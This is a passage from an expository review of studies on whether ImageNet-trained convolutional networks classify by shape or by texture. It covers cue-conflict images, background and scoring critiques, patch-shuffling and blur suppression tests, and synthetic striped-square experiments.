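where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that the user chooses. The program changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers $L$, and repeats this many times. The cat's contours stay in place because the content record keeps positions. The skin spreads over the whole picture, background included, because a Gram matrix does not record positions.

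Usually no image satisfies both demands, so the result is a compromise that depends on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$. Gatys and colleagues write that content and style cannot be completely separated, and they suggest adjusting the ratio for each pair of pictures until the result is visually appealing. This works well for art but is a problem for an experiment on preferences, because no ratio guarantees equal amounts of shape and texture.

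### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to make images with the shape of one category and the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle, clock and truck. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals, these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so their texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. This fits the paper's definition of texture as an image region with the same statistics throughout, even though each bottle in the picture has a shape.

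The researchers tested four networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and replaced any source picture that at least one of them misclassified. This was sensible, because if a network can't recognise elephant skin by itself, its failure to answer "elephant" for a mixed image isn't evidence that it prefers shape. But the check was stricter for texture than for shape. The texture pictures had to be recognisable from texture alone, whereas the object photographs had their natural surfaces, so a network could pass the check on a cat photograph by recognising the fur.

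Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape category and texture category, 1,280 in total. Their analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture categories were the same, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture, so the score depends on the other 1,200.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) had already worked out a procedure for comparing people with networks in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. A person looks at a small square for 300 milliseconds, then briefly sees the image, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The person then has a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The noise is meant to limit feedback within the brain's visual system, because these networks pass information only forwards. In the texture study, the main text says the image is shown for 300 milliseconds, but the appendix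 says 200. The appendix is probably right, since only 200 fits its total of 2.2 seconds per trial and 47 minutes for all 1,280 images.

Ten people took part in the main experiment. They were told to click on the category they saw and to guess if unsure. They were also told that there was no right or wrong answer. The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

A network trained on ImageNet gives 1,000 probabilities, which the researchers had to reduce to 16, one for each everyday category. The earlier study added the probabilities of all the ImageNet categories within each everyday category, such as all the breeds of dog. Tartaglini and colleagues say the texture study averaged them instead. Averaging seems fairer, because adding would give "dog" contributions from more than a hundred breeds. Under either rule, the network's answer is the everyday category with the highest result.

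If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, the shape-bias score is

$$B = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

Answers that match neither drop out.

### What people and networks answered

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture of an image, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. In the best-known example, a tabby cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

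Geirhos and colleagues had also tried simpler images with less texture. People and networks recognised greyscale photographs about as well as coloured ones. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even larger on line drawings. The researchers did not want to rely on these results, because a network trained on photographs may fail on a line drawing just because the drawing looks unlike anything in the training set. They used style transfer to try to avoid this problem by keeping the images closer to natural ones.

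In one of three control experiments, new groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. Those told to go by shape answered almost exactly as the original group had, which suggests that people go by shape unless told otherwise. Those told to ignore the shape and click on the texture category still showed a substantial shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape, but the participants may instead have been unable to tell what the textures were.

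Another control tested whether ImageNet was responsible for the texture bias. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, had a similar bias to a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Three other networks trained on ImageNet, one very deep, one very wide and one very small, also had a similar bias. Training can still change the bias, since a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with the images redrawn in the styles of random paintings, had a shape bias of 81%.

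The remaining control did not use style transfer. The researchers cut object silhouettes out of texture pictures, producing images such as a cat-shaped piece of elephant skin on a white background. Again, the 32 people who saw the images classified them mostly by shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker than before. Geirhos and colleagues put this result in the appendix and call it much harder to interpret, because such images don't separate shape from texture as cleanly. That concern is fair, since a filled silhouette lacks all the contours inside the object. But the bias could also have weakened for the simpler reason that the texture no longer covered the background.

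Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested this with the original style-transfer images. They changed only the images, keeping the same network (ResNet-50) and scoring. The table gives their shape-bias scores. Its other columns, calculated from their figures, give the shares of all images that the network assigned to the shape category (shape accuracy) and to the texture category (texture accuracy).

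| Images | Shape-bias score (%) | Shape accuracy (%) | Texture accuracy (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4 | 14.1 | 51.7 | 34.2 |
| White background | 66.3 | 44.0 | 22.3 | 33.7 |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7 | 50.1 | 7.0 | 42.9 |
| White background, object at quarter size | 89.1 | 38.0 | 4.7 | 57.3 |

Removing the texture from the background was enough to turn a strong texture bias into a shape bias. When Wolff and Wolff put a landscape behind the object instead of plain white, the score was 55.2%, so the white background itself probably contributed a little to the shape bias. Shrinking the object raised the score further. Their explanation is that an object's textured area grows with the square of its width, while the length of its outline grows only in proportion to its width, so a large object has more texture relative to its outline.

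The Tartaglini experiments had found a change in the same direction, though with a white background their ResNet-50 only slightly favored shape over texture. Both results undermine the idea that 22% is a fixed property of ResNet-50, since the score also depends on the images.

### Why shape can beat colour and lose to texture

The texture result is compatible with the finding of Ritter and colleagues that networks match objects by shape, because they tested shape only against colour. A network can rely more on texture than on shape, and more on shape than on colour. The greyscale photographs support this ranking, since removing colour hardly affected the networks' accuracy.

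In a test of shape against colour, the shape match may also share the probe's texture, as the silver and black tuning forks do. A network that relied only on local patterns could then choose the black fork, and the test would count this as a shape choice.

The two studies also tested different networks. Ritter and colleagues used Inception. A later version, InceptionV3, scores about 50% on the cue-conflict images, far above ResNet-50.

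Convolutional networks may not have a stable ranking of cues. Wolff and Wolff trained a small network, ResNet-18, on artificial images that each contained two of ten features: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. Then they showed it combinations in which the two features indicated different categories. The network tended to follow the feature that covered more pixels, whether it was a shape, a texture or a colour. When the researchers made the large features small and the small ones large, the preferences reversed. The network also relied less on a feature that varied more within its category or was sometimes missing during training. These artificial images are very different from photographs, but the experiment shows that a researcher could easily produce a preference for any cue by choosing the stimuli.

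### Doubts about the images and the score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough criticism of the cue-conflict test so far in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They accept the test's aim but argue that neither its images nor its score can measure bias reliably.

Kim and colleagues first object that the shape and texture cues are not fully separated. Style transfer defines shape and texture by what VGG-19 computes, which need not be what people mean by the words. To check, they compared how well many networks recognised each category in the cue-conflict images and in images showing only shape, either as silhouettes or as edges. If style transfer isolated shape, categories that are easy to recognise from silhouettes and edges should also be easy to recognise from the shape cue. Recognition from the shape cue did correlate with recognition from edges, but hardly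 with recognition from silhouettes, which carry the overall form. Recognition from the texture cue should have been unrelated to both, but it showed some correlation with them. This is not surprising, because some texture sources, such as a picture of many bottles, contain the shapes of objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) also finds colour and pieces of outline in the texture cues.

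Independent evidence indicates that Gram matrices are an imperfect stand-in for texture as people see it. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) took 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 textures, such as striped, bumpy and woven. They computed Gram matrices with twelve networks and had a program group the pictures by similarity. A picture's group provided at most about 2.7 of the roughly 5.5 bits of information needed to identify the category people had given it. A trained classifier might extract more from the same matrices, but pictures with similar Gram matrices often look to people like different textures.

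Kim and colleagues also find that one cue often overwhelms the other. In one image, elephant skin hides the shape of a keyboard, and in another, a texture made of clocks hides a bear. If a network answers "clock" for the second image, that isn't evidence that it prefers texture to shape, because the bear isn't visible.

To measure how recognisable the cues are, they asked 22 people to name both the shape category and the texture category of cue-conflict images. People named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. The researchers also calculated how far people agreed with one another, using Fleiss' kappa:

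$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e},$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the share of pairs of people who give the same answer and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If answers were spread evenly over 16 categories, a kappa of 0.29 would mean that two people gave the same answer about a third of the time.

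Given these figures, the people whom Geirhos and colleagues told to answer by texture may have failed because they couldn't identify the textures, and the same difficulty must account for some of the original 95.9%. With no instruction, ResNet-50 (first row of the table above) gave the texture category for 52% of the images, more often than Kim's participants did when they were trying to. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the images contain texture information that networks can use and people largely can't. This might be expected, since a program made the images by matching the internal statistics of a network.

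Another objection is that the shape-bias score depends only on the ratio of shape accuracy to texture accuracy. A network with a shape accuracy of 8% and a texture accuracy of 2% gets the same score, 80%, as one with accuracies of 80% and 20%, which recognises ten times as many shapes. A rising score may therefore mean only that a network has become worse at texture. In the last two rows of the Wolff table, for example, shrinking the object from half size to a quarter raised the score from 87.7% to 89.1%, but the share of shapes the network recognised fell from 50% to 38%.

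Finally, Kim and colleagues object to reducing 1,000 labels to 16 categories. Suppose a network's three most probable answers are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order. Rabbit is not among the 16, so the test records "cat". If the image has the shape of a cat, the network gets credit for a shape it did not really recognise. Accuracy is much lower when all 1,000 labels are available. On average, convolutional networks then gave the right shape category for only 4% of the cue-conflict images and the right texture category for 21%.

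But this objection matters less for the shape-bias score. In the researchers' own figures, ResNet-50's score falls from 22% with the restricted labels to 18 or 19% with the full set, and VGG-16's falls from 11% to 10%. Restricting the labels makes the networks give many answers they would not otherwise have given, but these split between shape and texture in roughly the same proportion as the rest.

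### Outlines and shuffled surfaces

As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built a test called REFINED-BIAS. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. Each category has 300 images, for a total of 6,000.

To make a shape image, a program finds the object in a photograph, blurs the surface inside it, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches of four sizes from the interior of the object, away from the edges, and shuffles them. The researchers then removed poor results by hand. People found the new images much clearer, identifying 99% of the shapes (kappa 0.98) and 87% of the textures (kappa 0.80).

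The new score uses all 1,000 labels and gives partial credit. If the correct label is the network's top answer, the image earns 1 point. If it is second, it earns 1/2, and if it is hundredth, 1/100. Shape sensitivity is the average over the $N$ shape images,

$$S_{\text{shape}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label, and texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images. Kim and colleagues report both numbers, together with a preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

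The table lists the new measures alongside the cue-conflict scores that Kim and colleagues obtained with the restricted labels for the same networks. The preferences are calculated from the two sensitivities.

| Network | Cue-conflict score (%) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | New shape preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 6.5 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 6.2 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 23 |
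| AlexNet | 26.4 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 39 |
| VGG-16 | 11.3 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 45 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.4 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 55 |
| InceptionV3 | 50.4 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 57 |

The BagNets are a useful check, because their design prevents them from using the overall outline. Both tests put them at the bottom, as they should. The tests disagree about AlexNet. On the cue-conflict images it appears more shape-biased than VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but it is clearly worse than either at recognising outlines. (Its score of 26.4% is also well below the 42.9% that Geirhos and colleagues reported. The two groups may have used differently trained copies of the network.)

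The differences are larger when the design stays the same and the training changes. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50. Some had undergone adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes chosen to mislead the network. In the version trained with the largest changes, the cue-conflict score rose from 22% to 74%, closer to human vision on that measure, but shape sensitivity fell from 0.56 to 0.43. Because the cue-conflict score is a ratio, it also can't show when a network gets better at both shape and texture. One recipe that blends training photographs together raised shape sensitivity to 0.83 and texture sensitivity to 0.67, while the cue-conflict score fell slightly, to 21%.

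Cue-conflict scores don't have a consistent relationship with accuracy. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, measured 624 ImageNet networks, including many that are not convolutional. Their cue-conflict scores ran from about 10% to 60%, and more accurate networks tended to score higher ($r = 0.45$). Kim and colleagues also find this trend when they compare different designs, but when they compare ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones score lower. With the new measure, the more accurate ResNet-50s are better at both shape and texture. This makes more sense than either trend, since a network that can use more cues should make fewer mistakes.

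One problem with REFINED-BIAS is that its shape images are white lines on black, an unfamiliar style close to the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues were reluctant to rely on. Kim and colleagues answer that convolutional networks correctly name 46% of the shape images with their top guess, so the style can't make the test useless. But it could still affect the comparisons. A training method that makes networks better at recognizing unusual-looking images in general would raise their measured shape sensitivity without teaching them anything about shape.

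The choice of categories also affects the results. When the researchers used categories without a distinctive shape or texture, the expected effects of shape-focused training were no longer statistically significant. They also defend the new test partly on the grounds that its results match what they expected each training method to do, which is persuasive only to readers who share those expectations.

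More fundamentally, the new test no longer puts shape and texture in conflict. Each image has only one cue, and the network's shape score comes from hourglasses while its texture score comes from strawberries. ResNet-50's even result means that it recognizes the outlines of things like hourglasses about as well as the surfaces of things like strawberries. It might still favor one cue if an hourglass had the surface of a strawberry, just as a person who reads French and German equally well may always choose the French side of a bilingual leaflet. Kim and colleagues maintain that their test still measures preference, and does so more precisely, but it seems better to treat it as a measure of ability. Because the two tests then measure different things, ResNet-50 can be balanced on the new one and texture-biased on the old one.

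### How much of the original finding survives

Later studies have reproduced the observation. On the original images, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22.1% for Geirhos and colleagues, 21.4% for Wolff and Wolff, and 22.2% for Kim and colleagues. People behave very differently on the same images, and unreadable textures can't explain all of that difference. When asked to name the shape, people do so correctly for 78% of the images, whereas ResNet-50 gives the shape category for 14%. When texture covers the whole image, the network does not use contours the way people do.

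The effect also appears without style transfer. *3DB* (2021), which describes a system for testing networks on computer-rendered scenes, combined eight three-dimensional models of objects with seven animal skins. The renderings look nearly photographic, and the skin covers only the object. On images that a network had classified correctly with the normal surface, each skin cut accuracy by 90 to 95%, so an intact outline with realistic shading was rarely enough for a correct classification.

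The original paper's broader conclusion, that ImageNet networks classify objects by local texture instead of global shape, is much less secure. If it were true in general, ResNet-50 should still have classified images by the object's texture after the background texture was removed, but it mostly classified them by shape. The conclusion also assumes that networks must use either texture or global shape, and the fingers and beaks that the BagNets relied on are neither. A network that recognised objects by small, distinctive contours would do badly on silhouettes and well on scrambled photographs. It might also classify a cue-conflict image with a "bottle texture" as a bottle because the texture contains bottle outlines.

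The same doubt applies to the *3DB* result. The 90 to 95% loss of accuracy shows that the networks needed something about the original surface, but not that they mistook a cup with zebra stripes for a zebra. A new surface can also hide the handles, seams and edges inside an object's outline.

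## Removing one cue at a time

A cue-conflict image shows which cue a network follows when shape and texture indicate different classes. In ordinary photographs the two nearly always indicate the same class, so the cue a network follows in a conflict may not be the one it depends on to recognize objects in photographs.

Suppose a network classifies an image by texture whenever the texture is distinctive, and otherwise by shape. Of 100 ordinary photographs, 30 show things with distinctive textures, such as zebras, and 70 show things with plain surfaces, such as cars. In a cue-conflict test, every image has a distinctive texture, so the network always classifies by texture and its shape-bias score is 0%. But if an experimenter smooths away the textures in the ordinary photographs, the network uses shape and still gets all 100 right. If the experimenter destroys the shapes instead, it gets only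 30 right. So the network classifies by texture when the two cues conflict, even though its accuracy on ordinary photographs depends more on shape.

To measure how much a network relies on a cue, an experimenter weakens that cue in ordinary images and counts how many the network still recognises. Tom Burgert and three colleagues did this for shape, texture and colour in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They originally wanted to compare networks trained on everyday photographs with networks trained on satellite images, according to *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI “Sees” Images*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where three of the four work. The cue-conflict test was unsuitable because it works only for everyday photographs.

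### Objections to the hybrid images

Burgert and colleagues also think the cue-conflict test is flawed, partly because its textures contain shape cues. In an image of a boat with the texture of chairs, for example, a network that answers "chair" may have recognised pieces of chair outlines.

Texture in the background can also bias the test toward texture. Convolutional networks pool evidence from all positions in the image, so a texture that fills the picture adds to its category's score everywhere, while the outline occupies only a narrow strip. The experiments that whitened the background support this objection. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) made a larger comparison, testing 86 networks, not all of them convolutional, on cue-conflict images with and without background texture. Removing the background texture raised shape-bias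 scores consistently and substantially.

Their last objection, which Tartaglini and colleagues had also raised, is that the shape-like response icons may have biased people towards the shape category. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own experiment but did not repeat the cue-conflict test with written names, so the size of this effect is unknown. It is probably small, because people find the shapes in these images much easier to name than the textures.

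### Shuffled tiles and smoothed surfaces

Burgert and colleagues disrupted shape with patch shuffling, which cuts an image into square tiles and shuffles them at random. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 3 × 3 grid gives tiles about 75 pixels across. One tile might hold a cat's whole face, but the outline of the cat is gone. The researchers call this suppression of global shape. A 6 × 6 grid gives tiles about 37 pixels across and breaks up the face as well, which they call suppression of local shape.

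To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the values of two pixels and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, the new value is

$$x'_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_s^2} - \frac{(x_i - x_j)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_c$ set how quickly the weight falls with distance and with difference in colour. Neighbouring hairs have similar colours, so they blend into a smooth patch. A pixel on the far side of a strong edge gets little weight, so the edge survives. To remove colour, the researchers converted the images to greyscale.

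They checked these operations with two measures of fine surface detail (texture) and two of how well the edges match those of the original (shape). By these measures, the bilateral filter preserved 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape. Shuffling on the 6 × 6 grid preserved 100% of the texture and 18% of the shape.

That 100% can overstate how well shuffling preserves texture. The formula caps the texture measures at 100%, so they can't reflect the artificial edges that appear between tiles. It also doesn't measure whether a pattern is still recognisable. For example, a giraffe's patches can be wider than a 37-pixel tile, so shuffling cuts up the patches as well as the animal's shape.

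### What people and networks could do without

The experiment used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence. Twenty people each saw every photograph once, either intact or with one cue suppressed. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. Participants then picked one of the 16 category names from an alphabetical grid or clicked "not clear".

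Burgert and colleagues tested the networks on the same images. They added up each network's probabilities within each everyday category and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total exceeded 0.5. For each cue, they report retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. The table gives it as a percentage for people and for seven of the twelve networks.

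| | Without global shape (3 × 3) | Without local shape (6 × 6) | With texture smoothed | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
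| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The first five networks are convolutional. ViT is a vision transformer, a design that compares all parts of an image with one another instead of sliding small filters over it. The version of CLIP used here is also a vision transformer, trained on 400 million pictures paired with text. Its results are the closest to people's.

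Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and suggest that this reliance may have looked like a texture bias in the cue-conflict test. The pattern also holds across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, where the network kept an average of 24% of its accuracy after 6 × 6 shuffling and 62% after texture smoothing. Shuffling reduced accuracy more than smoothing did for 88% of the categories. The exceptions included categories with distinctive textures, such as zebra, stone wall, corn and guacamole. The 62% is well below the 80% for the 16 everyday categories, so texture seems to matter more when a network must distinguish one breed of terrier from another than when it only has to recognise a dog.

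The paper's title claims more than this. A suppression test never puts two cues in conflict, so it can't refute a finding about which cue a network follows when they do conflict. The imaginary network with the zebras and cars would appear to rely on shape in this test, yet still follow texture whenever shape and texture conflicted.

The 28% also probably doesn't measure reliance on shape alone. Only 2 to 3% of the 33-pixel squares in an image lie entirely inside one 37-pixel tile, so shuffling would disrupt nearly everything that a BagNet with 33-pixel patches uses, whether contour or texture. With 9-pixel patches, about two thirds of the squares would stay intact. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that ResNet-50 recognises objects by very fine texture alone, but it is weak evidence about coarser texture. The steep fall between the two grids suggests that much of what the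 network uses is too wide for a 37-pixel tile but fits inside a 75-pixel one.

Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges to the picture. As a control, Burgert and colleagues took the borders between the tiles of a shuffled image and laid them over the unshuffled original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with shuffling. The researchers conclude, correctly, that the lines can't explain the whole effect, but they alone caused about half as much loss as shuffling did. Some of that loss may come from disrupted shape, because the lines interrupt contours.

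The improvement from 28% to 62% came from training alone, since both networks are ResNet-50s. This is strong evidence that the convolutional design does not determine how much a network relies on local shape. It is less certain what the better training taught the network. The modern recipe runs for 600 passes through the photographs and includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. Training on these collages may simply have prepared the network for pictures with false edges and misplaced parts. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training and test pictures could have affected their results.

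The scoring rule also affects the comparison with people. When the researchers dropped the 0.5 threshold and took each network's most probable category, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy after 6 × 6 shuffling instead of 28%. ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, which nearly eliminated the gap between people and the best convolutional network. The ranking of the cues did not change.

Kim and colleagues used the Burgert test to compare ResNet-50s trained in various ways. They found no significant change in shape preference after two kinds of training that they expected to increase it. One distorts textures, and the other, contrastive learning, teaches a network to match altered versions of the same photograph. The test may be at fault, or the training may not have the effect they expected.

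### Skin, blood cells and farmland

Suppression doesn't require hybrid images, so it works for any collection of pictures. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five medical collections, including skin lesions and blood cells, and on five collections of satellite and aerial images. These collections have different numbers of categories, so the researchers corrected for guessing:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

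If guessing gives 50% accuracy and suppressing a cue lowers the network's accuracy from 90% to 60%, then $R$ is (60 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.25, even though the network still classifies two thirds as many images correctly as before.

Losing colour harmed the medical networks most, except on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Texture mattered most to the satellite networks, which also depended on colour and were less sensitive to shuffling than networks for everyday photographs. Pretraining on ImageNet shifted the satellite networks slightly towards shape and made them less dependent on texture and colour.

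These differences make sense, because a pathologist looks for stains and farmland has no characteristic outline. But the method is ambiguous, because a shuffled photograph of a field still looks like a field, while a shuffled cat is hard for anyone to recognise. The satellite networks may have kept more accuracy because they rely less on shape, or because shuffling removed less of the information that identifies the category.

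### Comparing equal amounts of damage

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) apply this objection to the comparison between shape and texture. If shuffling destroys more category information than smoothing does, a network will lose more accuracy from shuffling even if it relies equally on both cues. Measures of edges and surface detail can't show which destroys more category information. For example, moving a photograph of a cat five pixels to the side sharply lowers the shape measures because the edges no longer line up, even though the photograph still clearly shows a cat.

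The figures from Burgert's group suggest that shuffling removed shape more thoroughly than smoothing removed texture. Smoothing left about half of the measured texture, while 6 × 6 shuffling left less than a fifth of the measured shape.

Jiang and colleagues therefore devised a common scale, the Semantic Degradation Index. They convert every image into a long list of wavelet coefficients, which record how much coarse and fine detail there is in each part of the picture and in which direction it runs. A standard statistical method (linear discriminant analysis) then finds the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered images. In the resulting space, each image is a point $z_i$. If category $k$ has $n_k$ images with mean $\mu_k$, and $\mu$ is the mean of all the images, the separation between categories is

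$$J = \frac{\sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2}.$$

The top of the fraction is large when the categories lie far apart, and the bottom is small when each category forms a tight cluster. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the bottom to avoid division by zero.) The altered images go through the same steps, with nothing refitted, and the index is

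$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

If the separation is 4 for clean images and 3 for blurred ones, the index is 0.25. The researchers could then compare a blur and a distortion with the same index.

They also replaced the operations, using Gaussian blur to suppress texture and grid distortion to disrupt shape. Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels, including across edges. Grid distortion shifts the crossing points of a grid laid over the image and bends the picture between them. Unlike shuffling, this doesn't create false edges. At equal values of the index, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of Burgert's result.

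The new scale may not have caused the reversal. Before matching anything, Jiang and colleagues tested one representative setting of each operation. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion, and four of the five convolutional networks did worse with blur. Burgert and colleagues had also tried Gaussian blur and found much the same pattern as with the bilateral filter, so the switch from shuffling to bending is the likelier cause. Shuffling and bending are similarly destructive by the edge measures, but bending keeps a cat's ears and eyes connected, unlike shuffling. Putting shuffling itself on the new scale would be more informative.

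An index built from wavelet features may also not be neutral between blur and distortion. Before calculating the features, Jiang and colleagues shrink every image to 128 pixels across, whereas the networks receive images 224 pixels across. Shrinking discards much of the fine detail that blur removes, so the index can't fully count the loss of that detail as damage. The features also depend on position, so bending a picture changes them even where a person would still recognise every part. Both problems would make blur look too mild relative to distortion. A blur would then do more harm than a distortion with the same index value, and the comparison would exaggerate the networks' reliance on texture.

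The way Jiang and colleagues fitted the index adds to the uncertainty. They kept up to 512 dimensions, then used the same 800 clean images both to find the combinations that separate the categories and to measure how well those combinations separate clean images. With only 50 images per category, some of the separation probably reflects chance details of those photographs, which blur and distortion may erase at different rates. Three other ways of measuring separation gave broadly similar trends, but they appear to use the same wavelet features and so share their weaknesses.

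Burgert's participants saw the same altered images as the networks, so the networks' losses can also be compared with people's. People lost about 24% of their accuracy to 6 × 6 shuffling and only 2% to texture smoothing, so by this standard too, shuffling removed far more category information. ResNet-50 lost about three times as much as people did to shuffling and about ten times as much to smoothing, though the second ratio is imprecise because the human loss was so small. This suggests that the network could differ from people most in its reliance on texture in this experiment, even though shuffling reduced its accuracy more.

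Jiang and colleagues also tested five vision transformers, which generally kept more accuracy than the convolutional networks. The researchers used each network's features to predict brain activity in eight people who had looked at photographs in a scanner. When they blurred or distorted the network's copy of the photographs, the predictions also worsened less for the transformers.

### Striped squares and dotted circles

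The cues are hard to equate in photographs, so Ali Kayyam of the chip company BrainChip used much simpler pictures. *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) describes small networks that learned to distinguish squares filled with stripes from circles filled with dots. The images were 28 pixels wide, and the objects varied in size and position. Shape and texture each identified the category perfectly, so a network could learn the task from either.

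Kayyam then ran a conflict test, with dotted squares and striped circles, and a suppression test, with one cue removed. The convolutional networks followed texture in the conflict test and were more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam found the same pattern with textured versions of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, so for these stimuli the networks preferred the cue they relied on more.

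This shows that the two kinds of test can agree, but the suppression test did not treat shape and texture quite equally. As Kayyam points out, removing shape while keeping texture is harder than the reverse, because any patch of texture has an outline. The texture-only images therefore had texture across the whole picture, far more than the objects had in training. Critics found the same imbalance in the original cue-conflict images. The conflict test avoids it because its textures covered only the object.

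Kayyam argues from these results that the convolutional design itself causes texture bias, and that more data will not remove it. The experiment gives this limited support, because a fully connected network, which has no convolutional filters, also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. More likely, stripes and dots were the easier cue in these pictures. A modified convolutional network, in which few units are active at once, used shape more on the squares and circles but not on the digits or clothing. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith also found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) that convolutional networks learn to classify by shape as easily as by texture when the labels require it.

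### Small parts and whole outlines

Despite their opposite headline claims, the studies by Burgert, Jiang and Kayyam agree that a network can be sensitive to shape even if it follows texture when the two conflict, and that standard convolutional networks do not depend mainly on the outline of the whole object. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after 3 × 3 shuffling destroyed that outline. Jiang's convolutional networks kept 70 to 75% of theirs when distortion bent it, and Kayyam's followed texture even though the outline was visible. The abstract of Kayyam's paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), attributes most evidence of shape bias to reliance on local fragments, which is close to what Burgert's group means by local shape.

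The remaining disagreement is largely about what to call the smaller-scale information that the networks use. In *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (Quanta Magazine, 2019), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte said that "you can think of texture as shape at a fine scale". Gaussian blur softens fur, but also whiskers, claws and the rim of an eye. In the checks by Burgert and colleagues, it left only 66% of the shape measures, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter. A network that recognised animals by small, sharp contours would do worse under blur, which Jiang's test would count as reliance on texture, and under 6 × 6 shuffling, which Burgert's test would count as reliance on shape.

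## Recognising parts or recognising their arrangement

Recognising an object by its shape can draw on two abilities. One is recognising local contours, such as the point of an ear or the curve of a handle. The other is recognising how the parts are arranged, for example that the ears sit on a head and the head joins a body with four legs. Psychologists call recognition that depends on this arrangement configural processing. In simple scenes, local contours may be enough. Jarvers and Neumann (2023) point out in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* that the contours of a cat's ears can identify it.

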